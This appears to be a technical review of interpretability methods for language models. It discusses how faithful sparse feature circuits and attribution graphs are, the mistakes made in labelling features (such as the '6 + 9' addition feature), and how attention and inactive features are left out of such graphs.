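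Unnatural inputs could still account for part of the damage. If they were the main cause, setting errors to zero should do more harm than replacing them with their average, but the evidence is mixed. Zeroing did more harm when the group removed errors from a few layers at a time, but less when they removed nearly all the errors and restored features afterwards. A better test would be to swap in errors from a different sentence whose subject has the same grammatical number. These errors would be realistic and carry the right information about number, so any remaining damage would have to come from something else. It would also help to repeat the restoration separately for the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, because missing features tend to produce the linear part.

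Tim Hua also tested whether the errors hold combinations of simpler facts. He used sentences of the form "Bob: The city of Baku is in Ukraine", and one combination was whether either Alice was speaking or the statement was correct, but not both. A linear classifier could recover such combinations well from the SAE's reconstruction, and more accurately from the error. In further tests on other data, classifiers seemed to do better with the error than with the whole activation, but this advantage disappeared when he trained them with a better method, and he calls these results inconclusive.

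### Faithfulness near 0 and above 1

Sparse feature circuits can also have average scores that can't be read as a share of the model's behaviour. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one structure and then turn out to have another. "The guitarist knew the song" could end there, meaning that the guitarist knew the song, or continue with "was too long". "After the politician signed the bill" could be followed by a comma, which would mean that the politician signed the bill, or by "was", which would make the bill the subject of a new clause.

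They searched for the features that affect which continuation the model prefers, using 24 sentences of each type, and labelled the features by hand:

| Model | Sentence | Features | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "The guitarist knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70M | "After the politician signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2 2B | "The guitarist knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |
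| Gemma-2 2B | "After the politician signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |

The values are low mostly because the circuits are small. Hanna and Mueller kept only features with a fairly large effect, so that they could label them all by hand. In their early trials, automatic labelling tended to describe the topic or wording of a text and miss its grammar. A value close to 1 would have required many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and more than a thousand in Gemma.

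They suggest that the faithfulness is 3.48 because the circuit lacks many of the features that favour the garden-path reading. For example, if some features add 7 units to the preference and others subtract 5, the net effect is 2. A circuit with all the features that add and none that subtract would have a faithfulness of 7 / 2 = 3.5, even though every feature in it does what the graph shows.

With the same invented numbers, a circuit could include 4 of the 7 units of positive effect and 2 of the 5 units of negative effect. Its net effect would be 2 and its faithfulness 1, although it would miss half the total effect. Readers can tell from a score far from 1 that something is missing, but omissions that cancel out can still produce a score of 1.

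The averaging may have contributed too. Hanna and Mueller define faithfulness as the average of the per-sentence ratios, and a single sentence with a tiny denominator could greatly raise the mean of 24. They report that faithfulness moved slowly and unevenly towards 1 as they added features, which supports their explanation but doesn't exclude this one.

The features they did find seem to be real parts of the mechanism. In Pythia-70M, they raised the activations of subject-detecting features, switched off object-detecting ones, and made similar changes to features for the ends of clauses. This reversed the model's preference between the two readings of the politician sentences, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result also held on a larger benchmark that includes the original sentences and has nearly 8,000 of each type.

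In Gemma, a similar intervention on the guitarist sentences is harder to interpret. It raised the probability of a full stop from about 0.0005% to 0.4% and lowered that of "was" to almost zero. The full stop became more likely than "was", as intended, but more than 99% of the probability was on other words.

Low faithfulness matters most when a study concludes that a mechanism is absent. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma questions about complete garden-path sentences, such as whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled". The circuits for answering shared almost no features with those in the table, and the researchers concluded that the model doesn't repair its earlier reading. But the circuits in the table have faithfulness of 0.07 and 0.23, so the model could be reusing features that fell below the threshold. The same limitation applies to a further experiment, in which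 changing the labelled features had little effect on the answers.

Circuits don't always need hundreds of features to be faithful. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* places SAEs only at intervals in the residual stream and selects features with a learned mask instead of a threshold on their estimated effects. One of its circuits has 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. Using fewer SAEs also means fewer error terms. However, the graph leaves out all the layers between one SAE and the next, so a short list of features may leave several steps unexplained.

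### Circuits without reconstruction error

A circuit made of the model's own neurons has no reconstruction error, because nothing is reconstructed. But neurons seemed a poor alternative in the experiments on Pythia-70M, where Marks and colleagues needed around 1,500 of them to explain half the model's performance on agreement.

But they called any single entry of an activation vector a "neuron", including the entries of an MLP layer's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* instead uses the values inside the MLP, after the nonlinear function and before the second matrix multiplication. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller on the same four agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The paper proposes that this happens because the nonlinear function acts on each of these values separately, which gives individual neurons a distinct role. The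 second matrix then mixes the values, so a single entry of the output has no special meaning.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still needed somewhat more nodes than SAE circuits. The remaining difference disappeared with RelP, another way of scoring nodes. Like an attribution graph, RelP fixes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt. It also fixes the part of each MLP's nonlinear function that scales its input, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals. RelP needs one backward pass to compute the scores, while integrated gradients needed ten in this study. The paper uses these simplifications only to choose neurons, and tests the resulting circuits in the original model.

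About 200 neurons were enough to bring faithfulness close to 1 and completeness under ablation close to 0, which are nearly perfect scores. The researchers chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences per task and tested them on 40 new pairs. The main results are averages over the four tasks, so they don't show whether one task was much harder than the others. Experiments on two Gemma models also support the conclusion.

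Node counts make the SAE circuits look smaller than they are. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* follows the earlier method and lets a circuit include an error node if its score is high enough. Each error node counts as one node, just as a neuron does, but it stands for a vector of thousands of numbers. Two circuits of 200 nodes can therefore explain very different amounts of the computation, because one may have left the hardest part inside a few error nodes.

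Neuron circuits also leave out some of the computation. The 200-neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons, so the test doesn't examine how attention carries the number of the subject to the verb. In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues instead tested attention heads and left every MLP running. The agreement sentences also follow fixed patterns, which makes it easier for a small set of neurons to cover all of them.

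Another way to avoid the error term is to train the model differently. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, describes models in which most of the weights are zero. Each neuron has few connections, so researchers can follow the computation through the model's own parts without training a dictionary afterwards. However, a circuit found in such a model doesn't explain existing models trained in the usual way.

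In both cases, someone still has to work out what each unit means. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of different units from 0 to 100. Neurons scored between 30 and 36 on average, random SAE features scored 53, and the features most important for agreement scored 62. Most of those neurons were probably not the kind that works well in Llama, so the neuron scores may be too low. Neurons inside the MLP did better in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, but only for their strongest activations.

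*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* identifies small groups of neurons that link a city to its state when the model has to name the state's capital, and changing their activations changes the answer. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is harder to label. An SAE circuit might leave such a signal in an error node, which at least marks it as unexplained. A neuron circuit includes the same signal in an ordinary node, and the circuit's scores don't depend on whether anyone can describe what that node does.

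## Adding 36 and 59: features without labels or with wrong ones

An attribution graph's scores don't depend on its labels, and the labels are hard to check because nobody has a complete list of the texts on which a feature should be active. Two-digit addition is an exception, because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues could run Claude 3.5 Haiku on all of them and record exactly when each feature was active.

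### Two routes to 95

Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the model answers 95. According to the graph, it works out the approximate size of the answer and the last digit in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues describe both paths. For the size, features for adding a number near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which feeds a "sum is near 92" feature. For the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "6 + 9" feature, which feeds a "sum ends in 5" feature. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (Ameisen and colleagues also draw a third path, of intermediate precision.)

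They use an operand plot to check what each feature does. The plot is a square grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Each cell shows how active the feature is at the equals sign for that pair of numbers. A feature that depends on the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that depends on the last digits of both numbers appears as a regular pattern of dots. The plot completely describes when the feature is active at the equals sign on these 10,000 prompts.

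The "6 + 9" feature may look like an unnecessary extra step, but the model can't get from the two numbers to their sum without something like it. A feature that reads the two numbers directly has an input of the form

h(a, b) = p(a) + q(b)

where p and q are the contributions of the first and second number. It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

Suppose the feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, so both terms on the left are above its threshold. Then at least one term on the right must be too, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which sums to 5. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore needs an intermediate layer of features that each recognise particular pairs. Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup table features, and "6 + 9" is one of them.

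Interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. But doing the same to the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

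### How "6 + 9" became "sum ends in 5"

Ameisen and colleagues report that they made numerous mistakes when they labelled these features from text examples alone. For example, they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of the text that followed in the examples.

The texts that Lindsey and colleagues found for the "6 + 9" feature show how easily this can happen. One is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, but 1959 doesn't appear in the citation. Another is a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes ends at minute 45. A person reading these examples sees that a number ending in 5 comes next, but could miss the addition.

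The two labels cover very different numbers of sums. Of the 10,000 sums, 200 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in either order, while 1,000 have an answer ending in 5. The wrong label therefore implies that the feature is active on 800 sums where it should be inactive, such as 37 + 58.

An intervention on the original prompt wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Under either label, suppressing the feature on 36 + 59 should weaken the later "sum ends in 5" features and disturb the last digit of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues choose their labels before they see the intervention results, so they can't adjust a label to fit, but this doesn't help when two labels predict the same result. Someone has to think of a prompt on which the predictions differ, such as 37 + 58.

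Ameisen and colleagues also struggled to distinguish low-precision addition features of different scales. They couldn't always tell whether an addition feature responded only to a few inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in the texts.

These problems are probably worse for most other graphs, because the possible inputs, such as harmful requests, can't all be laid out on a grid. Ameisen and colleagues expect more mistakes with refusal features, which can differ in many subtle ways. They suspect that broad labels such as "harmful request" lump together features at different depths that do different jobs. For example, one feature might recognise a type of harm while another combines several such signals. A reader of the refusal graph can reasonably conclude that a feature is active on texts like the examples and that it promotes refusal on this prompt, but the label alone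 is weak evidence for anything more precise.

Even an operand plot is complete only for addition prompts. The plot for the "6 + 9" feature doesn't show that the feature is also active on journal citations, where it seems to perform the same addition. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a "9 + 9" feature on the *Polymer* citation, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

### The labelled share of a graph

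How much a reader can learn from a node depends on what researchers have done with it:

| Node | What is known about it | How the scores count it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled and tested | a description that survived a test which could have proved it wrong | explained |
| Labelled only | a description based on example texts | explained |
| Unlabelled | its activation and its edges | explained |
| Pruned | it had little influence compared with the nodes that remain | explained in the full graph, error in the pruned one |

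A researcher can measure how much influence runs through labelled features by counting every unlabelled feature as an error, like feature A in the worked graph. This means setting the rows of unlabelled features to zero in the matrix N of input shares, leaving the other rows unchanged, and adding up the powers of N as before. The tokens' total influence on the output is then the replacement score for the labelled part of the graph.

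If the same calculation counts only labelled and tested features as explained, the score will stay the same or fall. Publishing the score for all features, for labelled features and for tested features would show readers how much of an explanation depends on descriptions nobody has checked.

Ameisen and colleagues don't calculate such a score for their simplified diagrams, because they leave out boring features, such as those that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem, and a low score would partly reflect that choice. They leave it to future work to find a principled way of separating the interesting parts of a graph from the rest, and suggest ignoring features that are active on every prompt in a family.

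This is a fair reason not to treat such a score as a grade for the diagram. But without the score, readers can't tell whether a diagram leaves out 10% of the influence or 70%, or whether the missing part is boring or unknown. Researchers could label the boring features and leave them out of the drawing, but still count them in the score.

### The Dallas graph, measured

Birardi and Paulo (2026) made a measurement of this kind for a different model and prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They studied how Gemma-2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They compared the output of their own automatic method with a graph for this prompt that someone had already annotated by hand and published on Neuronpedia.

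In probe prompting, a language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The method then records the token on which each feature is most active in each prompt, and fixed rules turn the pattern into a label. For example, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is" in the Dallas prompt. On the new prompts it was most active on "is", "the" or "as", whichever came just before "capital", so the rules labelled it "say capital". The method resembles an operand plot, but uses about five inputs instead of 10,000.

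| Features that count as explained | Number | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the automatic groups | 458 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| In the human diagram | 21 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The graph had 1,182 features at the threshold Birardi and Paulo used, so the rules left 61% of them outside the eight groups. In the human diagram, 70% of the influence on the output either starts at an error node or passes through a feature that isn't shown. Its completeness score of 0.70 looks much better because it measures only one step at a time.

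An early version of the study, from November 2025, also scored complete graphs for five prompts, including this one. The replacement score averaged 0.70 when every feature counted as explained and 0.54 when only the grouped features did. About 30% of the influence therefore came from errors, and another 16% ran through features that the method couldn't group. The 0.54 overstates how much was explained, because it counts every feature the rules named, including those they named wrongly.

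Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by suppressing the features labelled as belonging to one state and amplifying those labelled as belonging to another, to see whether the model would name the second state's capital. They used Texas as the second state and each of the other 49 states as the first. The automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the human groups 38 times. Random sets of features never succeeded, and sets chosen only for their high influence succeeded at most six times.

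This is good evidence that the labels pick out features that matter. But the human diagram did almost as well as the automatic one despite its much lower replacement score, so a successful intervention is weak evidence of how much of the graph a diagram covers. The test also applies to whole groups. The 458 features are divided into eight groups, an average of more than 50 per group, so some features could have the wrong label without affecting the result.

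The success rate was 73% across all pairs of states, 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. The rate for random sets was at most 8% in all four cases. These figures are favourable because a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, at the best strength a search could find. Random sets got the same kind of search but only three attempts, and that difference can't explain such a large gap. Birardi and Paulo say they can't tell whether the failures come from their labels, the graphs or the transcoder. They also tuned their rules by hand on a few pilot circuits and haven't measured how sensitive the results are to the thresholds.

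### What a supernode hides

Labels in published diagrams usually belong to supernodes, which are groups of features, rather than to single features. Ameisen and colleagues accept that this grouping probably loses information. They don't measure how coherent the groups are and leave readers to judge.

Some groups are quite mixed. In a graph explaining why a model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, one supernode contains features that respond to the name "Michael", to other celebrities, or to both "Michael Jordan" and unrelated things. One of its features is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues include such a feature if one of the things it responds to is relevant to the prompt. This makes sense for explaining a single output, but the supernode's label doesn't describe what the feature does on other prompts.

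The strength of an arrow between two supernodes is an average. For each feature in the target group, Ameisen and colleagues add up the shares of its input that come from the source group. They then average these totals, giving more weight to features with more input from outside their own group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target group has two features with equal weight. If one gets 80% of its input from the source and the other gets none, the arrow has a strength of 40%. It would have the same strength if both got 40%, so the diagram doesn't show that one feature in the first case gets no input from the source.

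A group can also combine features that push the output in opposite directions. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand and try to avoid this. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often it happens when software does the grouping. Using questions about state capitals, they clustered neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by how each neuron depended on the prompt and how it affected the possible answers. With standard clustering methods, between 10% and 23% of the pairs within a cluster had opposite effects on every answer considered. Their own method, which requires two neurons to be similar in both respects, reduced this to about 0.1% or less. A label such as "Texas" could correctly describe what activates both neurons in an opposing pair but hide that one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it.

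### How to score an automatic label

Labelling a graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to do it for about 5 to 60 cents. The model describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes.

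They used two tests to compare the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for Gemma-2 2B. In feature detection, a language model is given the description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the feature that belongs to the supernode. In text detection, it is given ten texts and has to pick the five that activate a feature in the supernode.

| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Feature detection | Text detection |
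|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 | 67% | 82% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 27 | 81% | 82% |
| Automatic, all features | 208 | 93% | 83% |
| Random | – | 22% | 55% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups do at least about as well as the human ones on both tests. However, a language model writes new descriptions for the human groups too, replacing the names that people gave their supernodes. The tests therefore compare two ways of grouping features, and give little evidence about whether human or automatic labels are more accurate.

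The "6 + 9" mistake could pass both tests. If the language model described that feature as "sum ends in 5" and grouped it with real "sum ends in 5" features, the feature's description would match the group's. In text detection, the feature's example texts would all lead up to a number ending in 5, so they would be easy to tell apart from texts for unrelated features.

Patel and colleagues tried their method on arithmetic and report that the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. The method did much better on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, where the model has to identify a state or country before naming its capital. It found a supernode for this intermediate step in 97 graphs. In two of the other three, the right features were present but ungrouped, and in one they were missing from the pruned graph. Switching off the supernodes lowered the probability of the right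 answer, and doubling their activations raised it. The labels for these questions only have to distinguish Texas from other places, which is easier than distinguishing "6 + 9" from "sum ends in 5".

Arora and colleagues argue that the usual evidence for labels is too narrow. Example texts show where a feature is most active, but not which earlier words made it active or how it affects words much later. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. Their method therefore produces two descriptions of each group, one of the input tokens that activate it and one of the outputs it promotes or suppresses.

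To score a description, a second language model uses it to predict a number for each token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the measured values. On eight groups from the state-capitals graphs, the average scores were:

| Description of | Human | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Outputs | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The automatic method has an advantage here because it writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score. With a correlation of 0.77, the predictions account for only about 60% of the variation in the measured values. Some large differences don't show in the averages. For example, on the inputs of the "say Austin" group, the human description scored 0.67 and the automatic one 0.44.

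Using a label to predict a feature's activity is a better test than using it to recognise example texts, because the prediction can be wrong where the feature is inactive. This test could catch the "6 + 9" mistake, but only if the prompts included sums such as 37 + 58. A researcher can include all 10,000 sums, but to test a refusal feature they would first have to guess which requests would separate the right label from a plausible wrong one.

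## A multiple-choice answer: causes the graph does not represent

An attribution graph can miss the decisive step even if every label is right and few nodes are errors. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku "In what year did World War II end?" with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answered B. The graph traces this answer to the token "B" in the list of options, partly through a feature that is active on text following "(b)" and partly through features that promote saying "B". It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, or why it chose option B rather than option A.

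The model's choice of answer depends on where its attention heads attend. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph does not show what caused them. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many prompts for which this makes their graphs "essentially useless". They chose their published case studies to avoid the problem, so those cases are little evidence of how common it is.

### Why "Sally"?

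The graph for a simpler prompt has the same problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output itself. These edges show that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" is in the text, but they don't show why it outputs "Sally" rather than other words in the text, such as "visiting" or "sad".

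Earlier research on small transformers had explained this kind of repetition. An induction head attends to whatever came after the previous occurrence of the current word. Here the current word is "Aunt", and "Sally" came after it last time. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains less of this example than older methods did.

The reason is that the graph follows what a head copies (OV) but not why it attends where it does (QK). The head's output at position q is

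output(q) = Σ α(q, k) · OV x(k)

where the sum runs over positions k up to and including q. Here x(k) is the residual stream at position k, and the attention weight α(q, k) depends on the residual streams at both positions. If an earlier feature changes slightly, the output changes by approximately

Σ α · OV Δx + Σ Δα · OV x

The first sum is the effect of copying different information, and the second is the effect of attending to different places. Freezing attention sets Δα to zero, which removes the second sum. The graph therefore credits a "Sally" feature for the information that the head copies, but it doesn't credit a feature that marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt for drawing the head's attention there. If the aunt feature has no other effect, its influence is zero and pruning will delete it.

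### Why the scores don't change

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one attention head carries the answer to the World War II question. The head gives option B an attention weight of 0.9, and a feature for the letter B would add 10 units to the "B" logit at full attention. The edge from the feature to the logit is then 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the feature gets all its input from the token "B" and the logit gets 1 more unit from an error node, the replacement score is 9/10, or 0.9.

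Now suppose the model mistakes 1776 for the right answer and gives the weight of 0.9 to option A instead. If the numbers for the letter A are the same, the graph for this wrong answer also has a replacement score of 0.9. Neither graph shows which year the model took to be correct, although that is why the answers differ.

The replacement score divides only the influence that travels along edges into explained and error. A frozen attention weight multiplies an edge, so it falls into neither category. Checking whether the edges add up wouldn't reveal this gap, because the 9 units and the 1 unit sum exactly to the logit's input. The scores also miss some effects of reconstruction errors. If an error on the token "1945" helps determine where the head attends, that effect has no edge, so it doesn't lower the score.

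Interventions can reveal the gap only if attention is free to change. A researcher could suppress the same feature twice, once with the original attention patterns and once letting the model recompute them. If the answer changes only in the second run, the feature acts through attention. Through further investigation, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that the graph hadn't pointed to. These features seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they were crucial to the answer.

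Researchers still freeze attention. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, treats attention as a constant when it builds graphs from cross-layer features.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues extend the graph to show why each head attends where it does and which heads carry each edge.

The first addition relies on the form of the attention score, the number a head computes for each pair of positions before turning the scores into weights. Leaving aside a scaling constant, the score is

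s(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

where W is a fixed matrix for the head. The current position q is the query side, and the position it might attend to, k, is the key side. Kamath and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream at each layer, so they can write each x as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, multiplying out the score gives

s(q, k) = Σ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms containing a bias or an error

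where i runs over the query-side features and j over the key-side ones. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features, which Kamath and colleagues call a QK attribution. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out in its own version of the formula, so the prompt matters only through the activations. There can be many pairs. With 100 active features on each side, a single head has 10,000 of them for just two tokens. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest.

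Errors can have a larger effect here than on an ordinary edge, because the score multiplies two reconstructions. Suppose a head compares the two sides along a single direction, and on each side the features supply 8 units and the error supplies 2. The score is 10 × 10 = 100, but pairs of features account for only 8 × 8 = 64. The other 36 involve an error on at least one side, so errors that make up a fifth of each side affect more than a third of the score. Real heads compare many directions and the terms can cancel, so the actual share could be smaller or larger.

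The second addition, called head loadings, splits the attention-mediated part of an edge between the heads. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, head h contributes

aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ vₛ) · αₕ

where Oₕ Vₕ is the head's OV matrix and αₕ is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. This calculation is difficult in the original graphs because an edge between distant layers can pass through several heads in sequence. With 12 heads per layer, an effect crossing four attention layers can go through any head or bypass them all at each layer, which makes 13⁴, or 28,561, routes before counting the token positions in between. Placing SAE features at every layer means that each edge crosses only one attention layer.

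The new edges may be harder to interpret or more specific to the prompt, because SAEs, unlike transcoders, don't make the links between features linear across the MLP layers. Kamath and colleagues also tried replacing the attention layers with a kind of transcoder, and training SAEs on the attention layers' outputs. In both cases, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. Extending a graph to cover more of the computation can therefore lower its replacement score, so it is misleading to compare the scores of graphs that include attention with those of graphs that don't.

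### What the extended graphs found

In the "Sally" prompt, one set of heads moves information from "Aunt" to the "Sally" that follows it. Query-side features for first names pair with key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". This produces a feature on "Sally" that marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads respond to names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it.

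Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the heads use them to compute attention. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The researchers had to intervene on about 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate, as backup heads do in GPT-2. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

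For the World War II question, the important pair is a query-side feature active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question and a key-side "correct answer" feature. The query side's bias also pairs with the "correct answer" feature, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model has to choose an option. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and, in some runs, added them to option A or C. They report that the results confirmed the mechanism.

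This explains how the model selects an option it has already recognised as correct, but only part of how it recognises 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features on the words of the question. When Kamath and colleagues tried to trace the connection between these tokens in more detail, they could not get past error nodes. The scores can count this gap, unlike the gap in attention they had already filled.

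Some answers depend more on which head carries an edge than on which features the edge connects. Claude 3.5 Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer get strong input from fairly generic noun features on "banana", which don't explain why the answers differ. The head loadings do explain it, because one set of heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set, the discordance heads, attends to it when the colour doesn't.

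They then changed the query-side input to these heads in the yellow prompt by suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one. The attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, using features for numbers separated by 5. The researchers did not find clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one in the question.

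### What a head does on other prompts

An explanation of one prompt can give too narrow a description of a head. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined one of the heads that select a multiple-choice answer. None of the ordinary texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. It also seems to help with tasks such as labelling the sentiment of a text or following a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. Different tasks use different features, which point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's weights map them close together.

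Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced and can't describe it precisely enough to test on new text. Another head seemed much simpler. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. Its QK attributions were consistent with it doing this for every such year, but when the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

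The words a head attends to also don't always reveal what information it uses. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a third head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied features for Zambia to that "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits their finding that this head tends to connect places that don't belong together.

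### Versions for open models

In their August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that the attention method had not been reproduced on open models. Researchers have since added attention to graphs for such models in a different way. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace each attention layer with many small units called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), only a few of which are active at a time. They designed the units for behaviours that are spread over several heads.

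Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model. The graphs come from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University and have separate nodes for transcoder features and Lorsa units. Selecting a Lorsa node shows the pairs of features that contributed most to its attention. This puts attention in the graph itself, but Luger and colleagues warn that such methods can split a single behaviour, such as the copying in the "Sally" prompt, across many units.

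Other work changes the model to make its attention easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained to attend to fewer tokens. The sparse version needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the attention-mediated effect between features. The explanations apply to the retrained model, which may not work exactly as the original does.

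*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) breaks attention scores into a small number of interpretable components and can measure how much of a score those components leave unexplained. Publishing that figure beside the replacement score would give readers information about attention that the replacement score can't provide.

### Why the model didn't attend elsewhere

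Explaining a score doesn't fully explain the attention pattern, because positions compete. A head converts its scores into weights with the softmax function:

α(q, k) = exp(s(q, k)) / Σ exp(s(q, j))

where the sum runs over all positions j that the head could attend to. Suppose there are three options, and the right one has a score of 4. If the other two have scores of 2, the right one gets 79% of the attention. If they also have scores of 4, it gets only a third. The QK attributions for the right option are the same in both cases, so the explanation has to include what kept the other scores low.

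Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they have to search them by hand for the important suppression. Luger and colleagues raise the related possibility that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score. They have studied only one pair of positions at a time, so they wouldn't see such a rule.

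Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem in their review. Attribution graphs show why a model behaved as it did on a prompt, but not why it didn't behave differently. Sometimes the reason is that a feature stayed inactive.

### "Can't answer" features and Michael Batkin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features. Features for familiar names, or for questions the model can answer, suppress them. The "can't answer" features are therefore inactive on a question about Michael Jordan, so the default graph omits both them and their suppression.

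The following invented numbers show what happens to one "can't answer" feature on a question about Jordan and on the same question about "Michael Batkin", a name the model doesn't recognise:

| | Michael Jordan | Michael Batkin |
|---|---|---|
| Input from the rest of the prompt | +5 | +5 |
| Input from features for known names | −8 | 0 |
| Total input | −3 | +5 |
| Activation | 0 | 5 |

On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" feature has an activation of zero, so all its outgoing edges are zero too. The graph therefore doesn't show that the Jordan features prevent a refusal by keeping this feature inactive. The replacement score doesn't reflect this omission either, because a path with zero strength adds nothing to the influence of features or errors.

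Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they know which one to add. Its incoming edges, such as the −8 in the table, then show what suppressed it. Finding the right feature is difficult because the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and on average only about 235 are active on a token.

Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by pairing prompts that had a known name with prompts that had an unknown name, and looking at features active in at least one prompt from each pair. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, which makes them candidates for the Jordan graph. An intervention can then test the explanation. If the Jordan features keep a "can't answer" feature inactive, suppressing them should activate it.

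This approach works only if researchers can guess which contrast matters. For example, comparing known and unknown names might not reveal a feature that stayed inactive because the question was harmless. Ameisen and colleagues point out that including inactive features this way gives up some of the main advantage of graphs, which is that researchers can explore them without starting from a hypothesis.

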